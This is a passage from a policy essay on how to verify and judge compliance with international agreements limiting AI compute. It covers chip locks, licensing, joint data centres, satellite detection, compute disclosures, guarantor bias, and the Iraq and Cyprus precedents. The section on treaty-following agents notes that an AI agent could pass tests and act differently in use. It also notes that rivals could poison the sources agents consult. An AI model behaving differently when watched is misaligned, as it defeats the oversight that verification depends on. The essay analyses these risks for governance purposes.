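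That compromise fails if A and B are the only approvers. A majority of two is two, so either state could refuse an extension and lock both states' AI chips. If one signature were enough, A could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old rules for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers its signatures, so that the approver couldn't sign two conflicting versions. How to do that is still a research question. With a third approver, a majority wouldn't have to be unanimous, but any two could threaten to lock the third's chips.

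A lapse would do less damage if the chips fell back on a permanent set of basic rules, which might allow small clusters and models that the approvers had already found safe. Aarne and Petrie expect this to be very hard to build into early versions.

Offline licensing is a simpler way to control chips. A chip works only while it has a valid licence, a small file that the licensor has signed for that chip. Each licence covers a limited time or amount of computing. The owner can load the file by hand, so the chip needs no internet connection and doesn't have to report to anyone. Petrie and Aarne think new firmware, the low-level code inside a device, might be able to add a licence requirement to existing chips.

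Licensing reverses the burden of proof. If B says that it lost 1,000 chips in transit, A doesn't have to prove that they are in a secret data centre, because the licensor can refuse to renew their licences until B produces them. Who can refuse depends on whose signature B's chips require. Snapback, under which penalties return unless a body votes to keep them lifted, shifts the burden similarly.

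| Signature required | Who can stop B's chips |
|---|---|
| A's | A alone, as in an agreement built around a single power |
| Both A's and B's | Either state |
| Either A's or B's | Only the two together, so B can always keep its own chips running |

If A's chips also required both signatures, each state could halt the other's AI work without sabotage or missiles. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a less explosive form of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They don't expect states to use the veto regularly. Its main value would be the leverage it gave a lagging state to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

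### Proof or enforcement

Agreements could use these chips in two ways. In what Aarne and Petrie call a verification-based agreement, the chips prove compliance but don't prevent violations. If B breaks a limit or refuses to supply proof, A has to respond in other ways, probably including abandoning the limits too. In a ruleset-based agreement, most or all AI chips enforce a shared set of rules that no state can change alone. B could still leave by making chips without guarantee processors, but that would take time, and A might notice.

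Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on proof would probably be more stable than a common rulebook, even though a common rulebook keeps B from simply changing its mind, because A could respond more easily if the technology failed. Suppose B secretly finds a flaw that unlocks all its chips. Under a common rulebook, the rules would still restrict A's chips, and B could refuse to sign an update that would change them. Under an agreement based on proof, A could resume its own training runs as soon as it discovered the breach.

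They support this with a simple model of two rivals. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, while losing a race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Neither state gains by cheating as long as

value of winning × (1 − chance that a race ends in catastrophe) × chance that the first to cheat wins < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, a state gains from cheating only if it has at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. Fast detection keeps that chance close to 50 per cent, because the victim can start racing almost immediately. A secret method of unlocking chips would raise the cheater's chance of winning.

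The result depends heavily on the value of winning. If winning is worth 2, a 56 per cent chance is enough to make cheating worthwhile. In the model, defeat by a rival is also no better than a catastrophe such as nuclear war. Aarne and Petrie accept that this is unrealistic and that a state less afraid of defeat would be more tempted to cheat.

Enforcement would be worth its risks if a few hours of forbidden computing could give B a decisive lead, because any response from A would then come too late. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie didn't find it plausible that B could gain such a lead so quickly.

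### A machine that neither side controls alone

Harack and colleagues propose a separate place for checking sensitive data, which they call a neutral mutually verified data centre. A and B would build, maintain and guard it together. To check B's work:

1. Equipment in B's own data centre produces cryptographic commitments, which work like the hashes in Cankaya's scheme.
2. B later sends the encrypted data to the joint site, where computers confirm that it matches the codes.
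3. A sends its tests, also encrypted, because B could prepare a model to pass tests it had already seen.
4. The joint site runs the tests and releases only the results.

Cankaya would put the checking computers inside the data centre under inspection. With a joint site, neither state would have to do the most sensitive work on a rival's premises, but they would have to agree on a location. If the site were in state A, for example, A could close it when A left the agreement.

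Both states would inspect the site's hardware, review its software and watch the building continuously, so neither would have to take the other's word for what the computers there did. They would also have to inspect and monitor the equipment in B's data centre, since codes that left out some of B's work would prove very little.

The AI chips themselves are the hardest part to trust because, as Harack and colleagues note, nobody can verify the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. They see fewer obstacles to putting new checking equipment elsewhere, such as in the network. That equipment could use older, simpler chips, whose production A and B could supervise together.

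With FlexHEGs, both blocs must trust every chip as well as a few sites. One of Aarne and Petrie's solutions is to give each device two guarantee processors, one from bloc A and one from bloc B, and to lock the device if their outputs differ. A back door in A's processor would then be useless without a matching one in B's. The blocs would still need a secure enclosure that both trusted, perhaps made of several layers from different countries.

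Inspectors could also examine a random sample of finished devices in detail. If they examined one device in every thousand, their chance of catching at least one of *n* compromised devices would be

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of detection is 63 per cent for 1,000 compromised devices but only about 10 per cent for 100. Sampling would work better against a state that needed thousands of unlocked chips for a training run than against a thief, who, Aarne and Petrie warn, may need only one compromised device to steal a powerful model.

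### How ready the technology is

The most mature component in 2026 is confidential computing, which runs work in a sealed part of a chip, as MIRI proposes for testing models. Nvidia has offered it on data-centre chips since the H100. Cloud customers use it to keep data from their provider, but a treaty would need it to withstand a government that has the machine in its own building. In October 2025 university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on similar protections in Intel and AMD processors. They connected less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory and extracted secret keys, including some that the processors use to prove they are running securely.

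Harack and colleagues estimate that states might design, build and install the network equipment with as little as several months of focused work, though they say the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale are unclear. The joint data centre is further off, and they list a roadmap for building one among the research still to be done. Overall, they judged in 2025 that states couldn't yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort.

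FlexHEGs will probably take longer. Petrie and Aarne wanted them ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build this decade. But they estimated that new AI chips with the equipment built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work to displace older chips in frontier development. No major manufacturer appears to have started. If one started in January 2027, the new chips would displace the older ones between late 2030 and late 2034. Adding parts to existing chips would be quicker, but an attacker could separate those parts from the chip more easily.

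Joint ownership of a frontier project needs less new technology, at least for checks inside the project. The main obstacle is finding governments willing to give up control.

### The judgements that remain

Someone still has to set the limit and keep changing it. If algorithms keep improving about threefold a year, approvers who renew the rules every three months would have to cut the compute limit by about a quarter each time to hold capability steady (1 ÷ 3^¼ ≈ 0.76). Each cut would need B's signature. If B agreed only to extend the old rules, the limit would weaken in practice without any breach by B. Disputes between A and B would then shift from past training runs toward the next version of the rules.

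Automatic checks will also produce unclear results. An attack could set off a tamper alarm, but so could a leaking cooling pipe. If a million chips each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm in a given year, there would be about 100 false alarms that year. Harack and colleagues leave negotiators to decide whether code can handle every case or whether people should step in when signals are ambiguous. Those people would be adjudicators, though they would have fewer cases than in an agreement without automatic checks.

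Other chips would fall outside the scheme. Companies have already sold millions of AI chips without guarantee processors, a state might make more in secret, and Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer graphics cards. They expect national intelligence agencies to look for large hidden clusters and report them to an international body. If B's unlisted building were full of unregistered chips, nothing inside would block or report a training run, and A would again have only its satellite photograph. A ban on all large unregistered clusters would make an inspector's task easier, but someone would still have to get the inspector into the building and decide how to interpret a refusal.

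### AI agents that follow a treaty

AI systems that can read a treaty might be able to apply rules about purpose that a chip can't. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that governments use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that obey instructions unless doing so would violate a chosen treaty. If the treaty banned cyberattacks on power grids and an official in A ordered one, A's agents would refuse. An exclusion agreement could similarly forbid agents to automate AI research.

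The agent would first have to decide what "AI research" meant. Suppose an official asks it to speed up software that B's scientists use both for weather forecasts and for training new models. A neutral judge would look for the best reading of the treaty, while a government lawyer might choose any defensible reading that allowed the work. The paper predicts that governments will want agents that give some weight to national interests. A's and B's agents could then apply the same words differently, and both governments could claim to comply.

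Governments could also try to influence the agents' sources. International law lets an interpreter consider how the parties have applied a treaty in practice, so a government could fill the internet with false accounts of that practice. The paper points to the Pravda network, which has published as many as 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence AI models. Agents could rely only on authenticated records, but the parties would have to agree on who authenticates them.

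The paper's remedies are to define the important terms in the treaty and, if necessary, create a tribunal whose interpretations the agents would follow. The tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases before real ones arose. People would still judge, but one ruling could guide thousands of later decisions by agents. The treaty could also make each state responsible for whatever its agents did, so B couldn't escape a finding of breach by claiming an agent had acted without orders.

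A would still need to know that B was using treaty-following agents and hadn't replaced them with obedient ones. One option in the paper is to compare samples of the legal judgements of B's agents with those of a certified agent from a third party. AI models' explanations of their decisions don't always match how they reached them, so an agent might give good answers in tests and act differently elsewhere. If B's agents automated AI research on the government's internal networks, A might not find out for a long time.

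Treaty-following AI is still mainly a legal and technical proposal. Developers already train models to follow written principles, and Scale AI has marketed a military model, Defense Llama, as trained on material that includes the laws of war. Neither kind of training lets a rival government confirm which rules an agent follows in use.

A tribunal would also depend on the continued support of the states that created it. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. If an AI tribunal lost its judges in the same way, the agents could keep applying its old rulings, but each government's agents would have to settle new questions for themselves.

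## How sure and how fast a finding of breach can be

Each of the four arrangements leaves at least some verdicts to people with a stake in them, and the harm this does depends on how strong the evidence is. If inspectors found a banned training run on the chips in B's building and every government could check the logs, even those friendly to B would struggle to acquit it. If A had only a satellite photograph and an informant it couldn't name, the verdict would depend mainly on what the judge already thought of B. Timing also matters, because an unsure judge who gets the evidence early can send the inspectors back. If the evidence comes late, B may have finished the run, and the judge must either act on a guess or let B keep the model.

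### What an alarm is worth

Suppose 5 per cent of 1,000 sites are breaking an agreement, and a test catches 90 per cent of breaches but wrongly flags 10 per cent of compliant sites. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

- Of the 50 sites in breach, the test flags 45.
- Of the 950 compliant sites, it flags 95.

Only 45 of the 140 alarms are genuine, so an alarm means a 32 per cent chance of breach. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also flags the site, the chance rises to 81 per cent (40.5 ÷ 50).

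A judge's opinion of B enters this calculation as the starting probability. The table shows how three judges would read the same alarms.

| Judge's belief before any alarm | After one alarm | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (trusts B) | 8% | 45% | 88% |
| 5% | 32% | 81% | 97% |
| 30% (suspects B) | 79% | 97% | Over 99% |

After one alarm, the most trusting and the most suspicious judge differ by 71 percentage points in how sure they are of a breach, and either could honestly reach the verdict they wanted. After three alarms, the gap is about 12 points.

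The alarms have to be independent, though. If B's building really housed a weather service, its power use and cooling equipment would both look suspicious for the same innocent reason, so the second alarm would add little to the first. A test of what the chips were computing would add much more.

A clean result is also informative. Of the 860 sites that the first test doesn't flag, only five (about 0.6 per cent) are in breach. That would reassure A about the sites it had tested, but not about any it hadn't found.

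### Finding undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how hard it is to find such sites. Both work at the Existential Risk Observatory, and Barten also co-wrote the conditional treaty proposal by Scholefield and colleagues. They start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under some form of control. That gives an enforcer three problems:

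- preventing escape, which means stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules;
- preventing uncontrolled acquisition, so that new chips go only to monitored sites;
- detecting hidden capacity, which means finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals under these headings, then asked how small a site could become before each measure stopped working. The proposals concentrate on preventing escape. They find that detecting hidden capacity fails first as the compute threshold falls. Inspectors can check known chips one by one and, in the worst case, cut the power to a whole site. New chips come from so few factories that governments could track the chips or even halt production. But a small hidden site looks much like any other commercial building.

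Their figures on existing chips come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch used public sources to locate the sites that house 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so a determined search could find more. It traced 15.7 million of the chips to the company that owned them, though that doesn't necessarily reveal where they are. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for, a hundred times as many as B has in its building.

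Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, so B's building is right at the limit. This threshold comes from a single open-source analysis, in which a classifier identified every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed every site below, of which there were only four. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. They also assume at first that nobody is trying to hide a site. If a state is trying, they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be difficult to conceal.

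Many compliant sites would also come under suspicion. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough power for about 100 H100s. A test that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of compliant sites would produce up to about 130 false alarms among sites above 10 megawatts and up to 3,000 among those above 0.1 megawatts.

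The size of the problem therefore depends on the limit negotiators choose. Four of the eight proposals would ban training runs above a certain size. The limit is 10²⁴ FLOP in Scher and colleagues' proposal, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the remaining two. Reaching those limits in 90 days would take about 320, 3,200 and 320,000 H100s respectively, running at 40 per cent of full speed. Only a site with 320,000 H100s is clearly large enough for satellites to detect.

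If the parties tracked all new chips, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. Nvidia already requires cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, software that checks where each chip is and whether it is genuine, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026). The software covers more than 100,000 chips, or about one in 200 of those in Epoch's count.

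Nvidia also profits from selling the chips it tracks. Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia's export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026) reported that members of Congress from both parties questioned the company's top lawyer in December and afterward doubted that Nvidia had overseen its exports properly. An adjudicator would want a way to check Nvidia's records independently.

### Checking what known chips do

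Once inspectors have located the chips, they still have to find out what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for work that uses thousands of AI chips over several months. The RAND working paper draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and had not yet gone through formal peer review.

A set of methods counts as a layer only if it can show whether the declared work happened as described, whether that work followed the rules, whether the declared chips did anything else, and whether there are any undeclared clusters. A cheat would look for the weakest of these four checks, so strength in the other three would help little.

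| Layer | Evidence | Can one rival show it to another without exposing secrets? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of each chip's own work | Yes, if the features are secure, because only the test result has to leave the site | Attackers can probably defeat the features in current chips |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | Yes, if computers that both sides trust analyse the samples | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
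| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical readings, plus repeated samples of the declared work | Yes, on the same condition | Small violations could fall within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Partly, if the programme limits what staff disclose and protects their identity | A small, loyal group might not report anything |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | Partly, if both sides agree on the questions | People may lie successfully |
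| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and other secret sources | Seldom, because the evidence can reveal its source | Other countries have trouble checking it |

The three technical layers could produce the most useful evidence for a shared verdict, but are the least ready. Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around them until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start much sooner. An adjudicator in the next few years would therefore depend heavily on informants and intelligence, the evidence that A would find hardest to show B.

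The UK AI Security Institute used built-in chip security to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology. Extending such checks to a treaty could be expensive if existing chips proved insecure, because replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

External sensors would avoid that expense. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines whether the current a chip draws matches the work its owner declared. The method compares the current with a reference, and the paper treats the case of an incomplete or corrupt reference separately from that of a complete one. In a treaty, B would presumably have to help produce the reference, so A would want to watch it being made.

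All these methods can produce ambiguous results. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then apply more intrusive checks to the suspicious work. If doubts remained, it could demand a temporary pause or impose a partial penalty. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* adds that rivals should agree on the order of these steps in advance, and that the steps must end by attributing the anomaly to either a technical error or malice. Such an attribution may not be possible in every case, but a procedure that could end without one would let A and B keep their original opinions.

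An adjudicator may also need to know who is responsible. If a company in B runs a forbidden job on rented chips, responsibility could lie with the company, the cloud provider or B's government. Baker and colleagues would require cloud providers and governments to report violations. B's government should usually be able to notice a breach on its own territory before a foreign inspector does, so its failure to report one would count against it. This assumes adequate domestic monitoring, the quality of which would vary between countries.

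### Compute allocation disclosures

Much of the evidence could come from AI companies' own records. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposed that companies regularly publish how they use their computing power and have third-party auditors check the figures. Lifland (2026) presents this in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* as a first step towards "pacing", or deliberately delaying more capable AI.

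Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain what a company would do:

1. It logs every job that uses its chips. Each entry includes the chip type, the number of chip-hours, the time and the person or account responsible. For research, the company also records the code, the datasets and any other jobs that the work started. For inference, it records which model ran, how much text it processed and whether the results fed into training.
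2. It converts the chip-hours into a common unit and estimates how much capacity was idle. AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs into those that could improve AI capabilities and those that couldn't.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and a description of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as unrelated to capabilities.

In Dean and Larsen's example of a disclosure, a company devotes 64 per cent of its computing power to capabilities research and 19 per cent to serving customers. According to Lifland, auditors must confirm that the computing they can see matches the published allocation, and that the company has no computing they can't see. The second task is a smaller version of the search for hidden sites, and access to the company's contracts and staff makes it easier.

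Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method couldn't reliably verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even then, but they have not measured this. When they posted the proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog the following day, Larsen and Dean (2026) wrote that they were "not very confident in any given detail".

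How much an error of 6 per cent matters depends on the rule. Larsen and Dean consider a cap of 15 per cent on capabilities research. If the error refers to a share of all the company's computing power, a company reporting 15 per cent might really be using 21 per cent. An auditor could still easily tell it apart from one using 64 per cent. But if a company with a million H100-equivalents used an undetected 6 per cent of them for one training run, those 60,000 chips could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about five days. The disclosures would therefore suit an agreement to slow research down much better than a ban on individual runs.

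A and B could also disagree about the categories. Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety, and they admit that the term is hard to define crisply. A and B could even dispute the number of operations. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn that technical ambiguities in how companies count compute create loopholes, and they propose seven principles for closing them. Settling the counting rules before signing would give A and B fewer excuses to dispute a result.

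An auditor's figures may also depend on who pays for them. Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* criticises a different scheme for private AI auditors, likening it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid for their own ratings and could go elsewhere if an agency was too strict. Lifland would ideally want the auditors to have government support. In an international agreement, A might not accept auditors supported by B's government, so A would probably want some part in choosing them.

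### How long a finding can take

The time before a finding includes the wait for a first sign of a possible breach, the investigation and the decision. A large new data centre may give that sign before B has installed any chips, but a run on chips B already operates may give no outward sign.

Meanwhile, AI capabilities are doubling every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity, according to estimates by Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Such estimates are usually based on how long a person would take to do the tasks that a system can complete. The table combines these doubling times with the rate that Scher and colleagues use, at which the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year.

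| Time taken | Precedent | Software capability | Cyber capability | Compute needed for the same capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | Access under the chemical weapons rules | 2% higher | 3% higher | 2% lower |
| Seven weeks | The IAEA's finding against North Korea | 17% higher | 25% higher | 14% lower |
| Two years | The Megaspeed investigation, still without a verdict | 11 times as high | 28 times as high | 89% lower |

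These averages suggest that a delay of a few weeks is tolerable if the concern is a gradual loss of position, though a single new model could bring a much larger jump than the average. If a dispute lasted years, as the one over Iran's nuclear programme did, the verdict would concern a model long out of date.

The current gap between the two countries also suggests how quickly a finding must come. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't closely follow American ones. If China cheated and the finding took more than half a year, China might have caught up by then. If the United States cheated, the same delay would let it extend a lead that China was already struggling to close. The state that is behind therefore has more reason to insist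 on speed, although it may also have more to hide.

As training gets cheaper, findings of breach become more urgent and harder to reach. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* explains that cheaper training lets more actors reach a given level of performance and lets those with the most computing power reach a higher one. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today. If training efficiency tripled each year, it would need only 10,000 in a little over two years, about the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably find. Newer chips would also fit the same computing power into a smaller site.

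Baker and colleagues conclude that probably no agreement can keep a fixed capability out of reach indefinitely. They think verification should focus on the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before others acquire them. That would make the adjudicator's job easier, because the relevant sites would usually be among the largest. But it would not satisfy Scher and colleagues, who want to prevent superintelligence altogether.

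Negotiators can speed up some findings by choosing rules that are easy to judge. If the agreement makes it a breach to refuse an inspector entry for more than 24 hours, the adjudicator only has to establish how long the refusal lasted. Even a judge who favoured B would have trouble finding that B had let the inspector in when it hadn't. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can already treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a more serious violation. The judge would still have to decide how severely to punish a refusal that might have an innocent explanation.

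### The conflict between assurance and secrecy

B may have good reasons to refuse. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare partly because A needs to see enough of B's programme to trust B, but could use what it sees against B in a later war. War on the Rocks draws on their work to argue that better checks expose more secrets.

In other work, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missiles with biological weapons. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has an obvious purpose. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may hold many unrelated commercial secrets. A training cluster is as conspicuous as a silo, but it resembles a fermenter in that the same chips may serve customers, researchers and the armed forces.

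To check a training run, inspectors may want to know how many chips B has, how B connects them and how heavily it uses them. From this they could also learn how quickly B can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Over time, even simple compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. B also has to consider what future AI systems could infer from data that A stores today.

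The disclosures that Dean and Larsen propose could reveal a company's plans to its rivals. If a company's share of computing for capabilities research dropped from 64 to 40 per cent in two weeks while its share for customers rose, a competitor might guess that a training run had ended and a new product was coming. American companies might accept revealing this much to each other, but Washington would be much less willing to give Beijing the same figures. Lifland considers public disclosure less important than verification, so an auditor could withhold the figures and tell a foreign rival only whether the company had stayed under its cap.

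The conflict would weaken if monitoring had what War on the Rocks calls "filterability". The equipment and the institution would then separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and B could confirm what the monitors had collected, kept and disclosed. The technical layers in Baker and colleagues' report and the joint data centre proposed by Harack and colleagues are both meant to do this. War on the Rocks says it is still "conjecture" whether such a filter could withstand a hostile state.

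Narrow questions would make filtering easier. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives examples of claims that verification tools might prove, such as that certain chips are only doing inference, or that a company is using a particular model that has passed certain tests. Amodo builds such tools, so it has an interest in promoting them, but each claim can be answered yes or no. If B answered one such question every two weeks, A would receive only 26 answers a year.

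If the answer is no, or the equipment fails, A will want to see more, and each further step in the investigation makes the filter less useful. B therefore risks most of its secrets during an accusation, when it trusts A least. The two could decide beforehand what an alarm would entitle A to see, and could let a third party examine the most sensitive material.

B's secrets also lose value at different rates. AI is improving so quickly that last year's training schedule would probably be of little use to A, but the location of a weak point in B's power supply might matter for a decade. B could reduce its losses by waiting a year to release detailed records, but A would then be checking a run whose model B had already replaced.

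## Whether a guarantor that judges will judge fairly

B is more likely to let inspectors into a sensitive building if it expects a fair verdict afterwards. When a single power guarantees the agreement, B's judge is A, which may gain or lose from whatever it decides. The argument against giving A both roles has four premises:

1. A has interests in the verdict.
2. The evidence of a breach is often ambiguous.
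3. When the evidence is ambiguous, A's interests affect what it decides.
4. Other states foresee this and have less reason to comply.

A clearly has interests of its own, since a state that cared nothing about the agreement wouldn't make the effort to uphold it. Some of these interests favour accuracy, because A wants to catch real breaches and could drive B out of the agreement by punishing an imaginary one. But A's chip makers may also want to keep selling to B, or its president may need B's help in a war elsewhere, and these interests influence the verdict whether or not B cheated. Governments on a shared body's council have such interests too, although the other members can outvote any one of them.

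Evidence is often ambiguous. After the single alarm described earlier, for example, the chance of a breach was only 32 per cent. Negotiators can reduce the ambiguity by writing rules that make compliance easy to judge, but they will struggle to write such rules for hidden sites and for capabilities.

Interests can affect judgement even when people are trying to be accurate. In an experiment that Linda Babcock and three colleagues published in 1995, pairs of students read the same file on a lawsuit over a road accident and tried to settle it, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. Of the pairs who learned their roles before reading the file, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of those who learned their roles afterwards. Students bargaining over small sums are very different from governments, which have staff to challenge them. But the result suggests that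 interests affect how people read evidence, and a later promise to be fair may not undo that.

### How interests shift the threshold for acting

A guarantor can also read the evidence correctly and still act too soon or too late. Let *p* be the chance that B has broken the agreement, and let

- W be the cost of punishing B if it is innocent;
- M be the cost of missing a real breach;
- b be A's private gain from acting, such as weakening a rival;
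- k be A's private cost of acting, such as losing an ally or a customer.

A acts if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

p × M + b > (1 − p) × W + k

which rearranges to

p > (W + k − b) ÷ (W + M)

The table uses illustrative numbers, with W = 10 and M = 30.

| Judge | Private gain (b) | Private cost (k) | Calculation | Acts when the chance of breach exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral judge | 0 | 0 | 10 ÷ 40 | 25% |
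| Eager guarantor | 8 | 0 | 2 ÷ 40 | 5% |
| Reluctant guarantor | 0 | 16 | 26 ÷ 40 | 65% |

The bias can therefore be towards acting or against it. After that single alarm, the neutral judge and the eager guarantor would act, but the reluctant guarantor would not. If a second, independent alarm raised the chance of breach to about 80 per cent, all three would act, so A's interests matter less when the evidence is strong.

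It stops helping when the interests are large enough. If A's private gain exceeds W, A will act without evidence. If A's private cost exceeds M, A won't act even when it is certain that B cheated.

### Whether others comply less

B's reason to comply depends on how much more likely A is to punish it for cheating than for behaving well. It complies if

(chance of punishment if B cheats − chance of punishment if B complies) × penalty > gain from cheating

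Suppose A uses two independent tests, each with the earlier error rates (10 per cent of breaches missed and 10 per cent of compliant sites flagged). An eager guarantor that punishes B after either alarm would punish B 99 per cent of the time if B cheated and 19 per cent of the time if B complied. A more cautious guarantor that waits for both alarms would punish B 81 per cent of the time if B cheated and 1 per cent of the time if B complied. Cheating raises B's chance of punishment by 80 percentage points in both cases, so a moderate bias needn't weaken B's incentive to comply.

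An extreme bias would destroy that incentive, because B would gain nothing by complying if A meant to punish it, or to excuse it, whatever the tests showed. A moderate bias matters more when B decides whether to join. A state that faces a 19 per cent chance of wrongful punishment at each check may refuse to sign, or demand far more chips in return.

### Iraq, 2002–03

The United States and Britain judged Iraq while UN inspectors were still working. Neither was a formal guarantor, but both had enforced the UN Security Council's terms for the 1991 ceasefire, which banned Iraq from holding chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. In November 2002 the council declared Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations and gave it a "final opportunity" to comply.

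Inspectors returned that month and made more than 700 visits by the following March. They concluded that one Iraqi missile, the Al Samoud 2, could fly farther than allowed, and Iraq began destroying its Al Samoud 2 missiles under their supervision. They found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, but Iraq couldn't fully document what had happened to its old ones. On 7 March Hans Blix, who led the UN commission responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, told the council that the remaining work would take months.

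The judges of Iraq's compliance disagreed. In *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a study for an American defence think tank, Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) observe that the United States and Britain were the only permanent members of the Security Council that held out for complete compliance. Blix stressed Iraq's failures, while the head of the IAEA, which handled nuclear matters, emphasised Iraq's compliance. Koch and colleagues can't tell whether the two men applied different standards or whether Iraq had been more open about its nuclear work.

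The United States and Britain failed to win the council's approval for force and decided for themselves. They invaded on 20 March with Australia and Poland, against the wishes of most UN members. A US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been wrong in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It found no sign that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions, though it had no mandate to examine how politicians used those conclusions.

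The threshold model can't show whether the American judgement was biased. US policy since 1998 had been to support removing Saddam Hussein, which gave Washington a reason to act that didn't depend on weapons. But after the attacks of September 2001, its leaders may also have sincerely believed that missing a real threat would do great harm. With W at 10 and M at 190, even a neutral judge would have the same 5 per cent threshold as the eager guarantor in the table, so outsiders can't tell from the decision alone whether fear or self-interest led to it.

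The refusal to wait is stronger evidence of bias. More information was arriving every week, and a judge who wanted to get the answer right would normally have allowed the few months that Blix asked for. American officials replied that Iraq was cooperating only because an army stood on its border, and that the army couldn't stay there indefinitely. That was a real reason not to wait, but it came from A's own military timetable, which an outside judge would not have shared.

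### Cyprus, 1974

When Cyprus became independent, the *Treaty of Guarantee* (1960) made Greece, Turkey and the United Kingdom guarantors of its independence and constitution. They also promised to oppose both partition and union with another state. If anyone broke the treaty, Article IV required the three to consult. If they couldn't act together, each could act alone, with the "sole aim" of restoring the order that the treaty had created. The treaty appointed nobody to decide whether there had been a breach, whether consultation had failed or what a guarantor's real aim was.

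The breach was hardly in doubt. On 15 July 1974 the Cypriot National Guard, directed by Greek officers, staged a coup against President Makarios, according to UNFICYP's *Events in the Summer of 1974*. Two days later Turkey's prime minister flew to London and asked Britain to intervene jointly with Turkey, but Britain declined. On 20 July Turkey invoked the treaty and landed troops.

The record of that day's debate, the UN Security Council's *Seventeen Hundred and Eighty-First Meeting* (1974), shows how little the guarantors agreed on. Greece's delegate argued that Turkey had met neither condition in Article IV, because the three guarantors hadn't exhausted their consultations and Turkey wanted to partition the island. Britain had invited Greece and Turkey to talks in London the next day and was still waiting for Turkey's answer. Greece, whose officers had led the coup, reserved the right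 to act as a guarantor under the same article. The Cypriot delegate complained that two of the island's guarantors were violating its independence. The council unanimously demanded an end to foreign military intervention but didn't rule on what Article IV allowed.

The president installed by the coup resigned on 23 July, which removed Turkey's best reason for intervening. Turkish forces nevertheless attacked again on 14 August, after talks in Geneva had failed, and took more than a third of the island, which remains divided. Turkey maintained that it was protecting Turkish Cypriots. They had been in danger, since the National Guard had responded to the July landing by attacking most of their quarters and villages, according to UNFICYP. But protecting them by occupying the north is hard to reconcile with a "sole aim" of restoring the 1960 order.

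Turkey was right that someone had broken the treaty, but its response went well beyond what the treaty allowed. Under an AI agreement, A might likewise be right that B had carried out one forbidden training run, and use that to justify disabling every large data centre in the country. B therefore needs a fair judge of both the breach and the response.

### The Pressler Amendment, 1985–90

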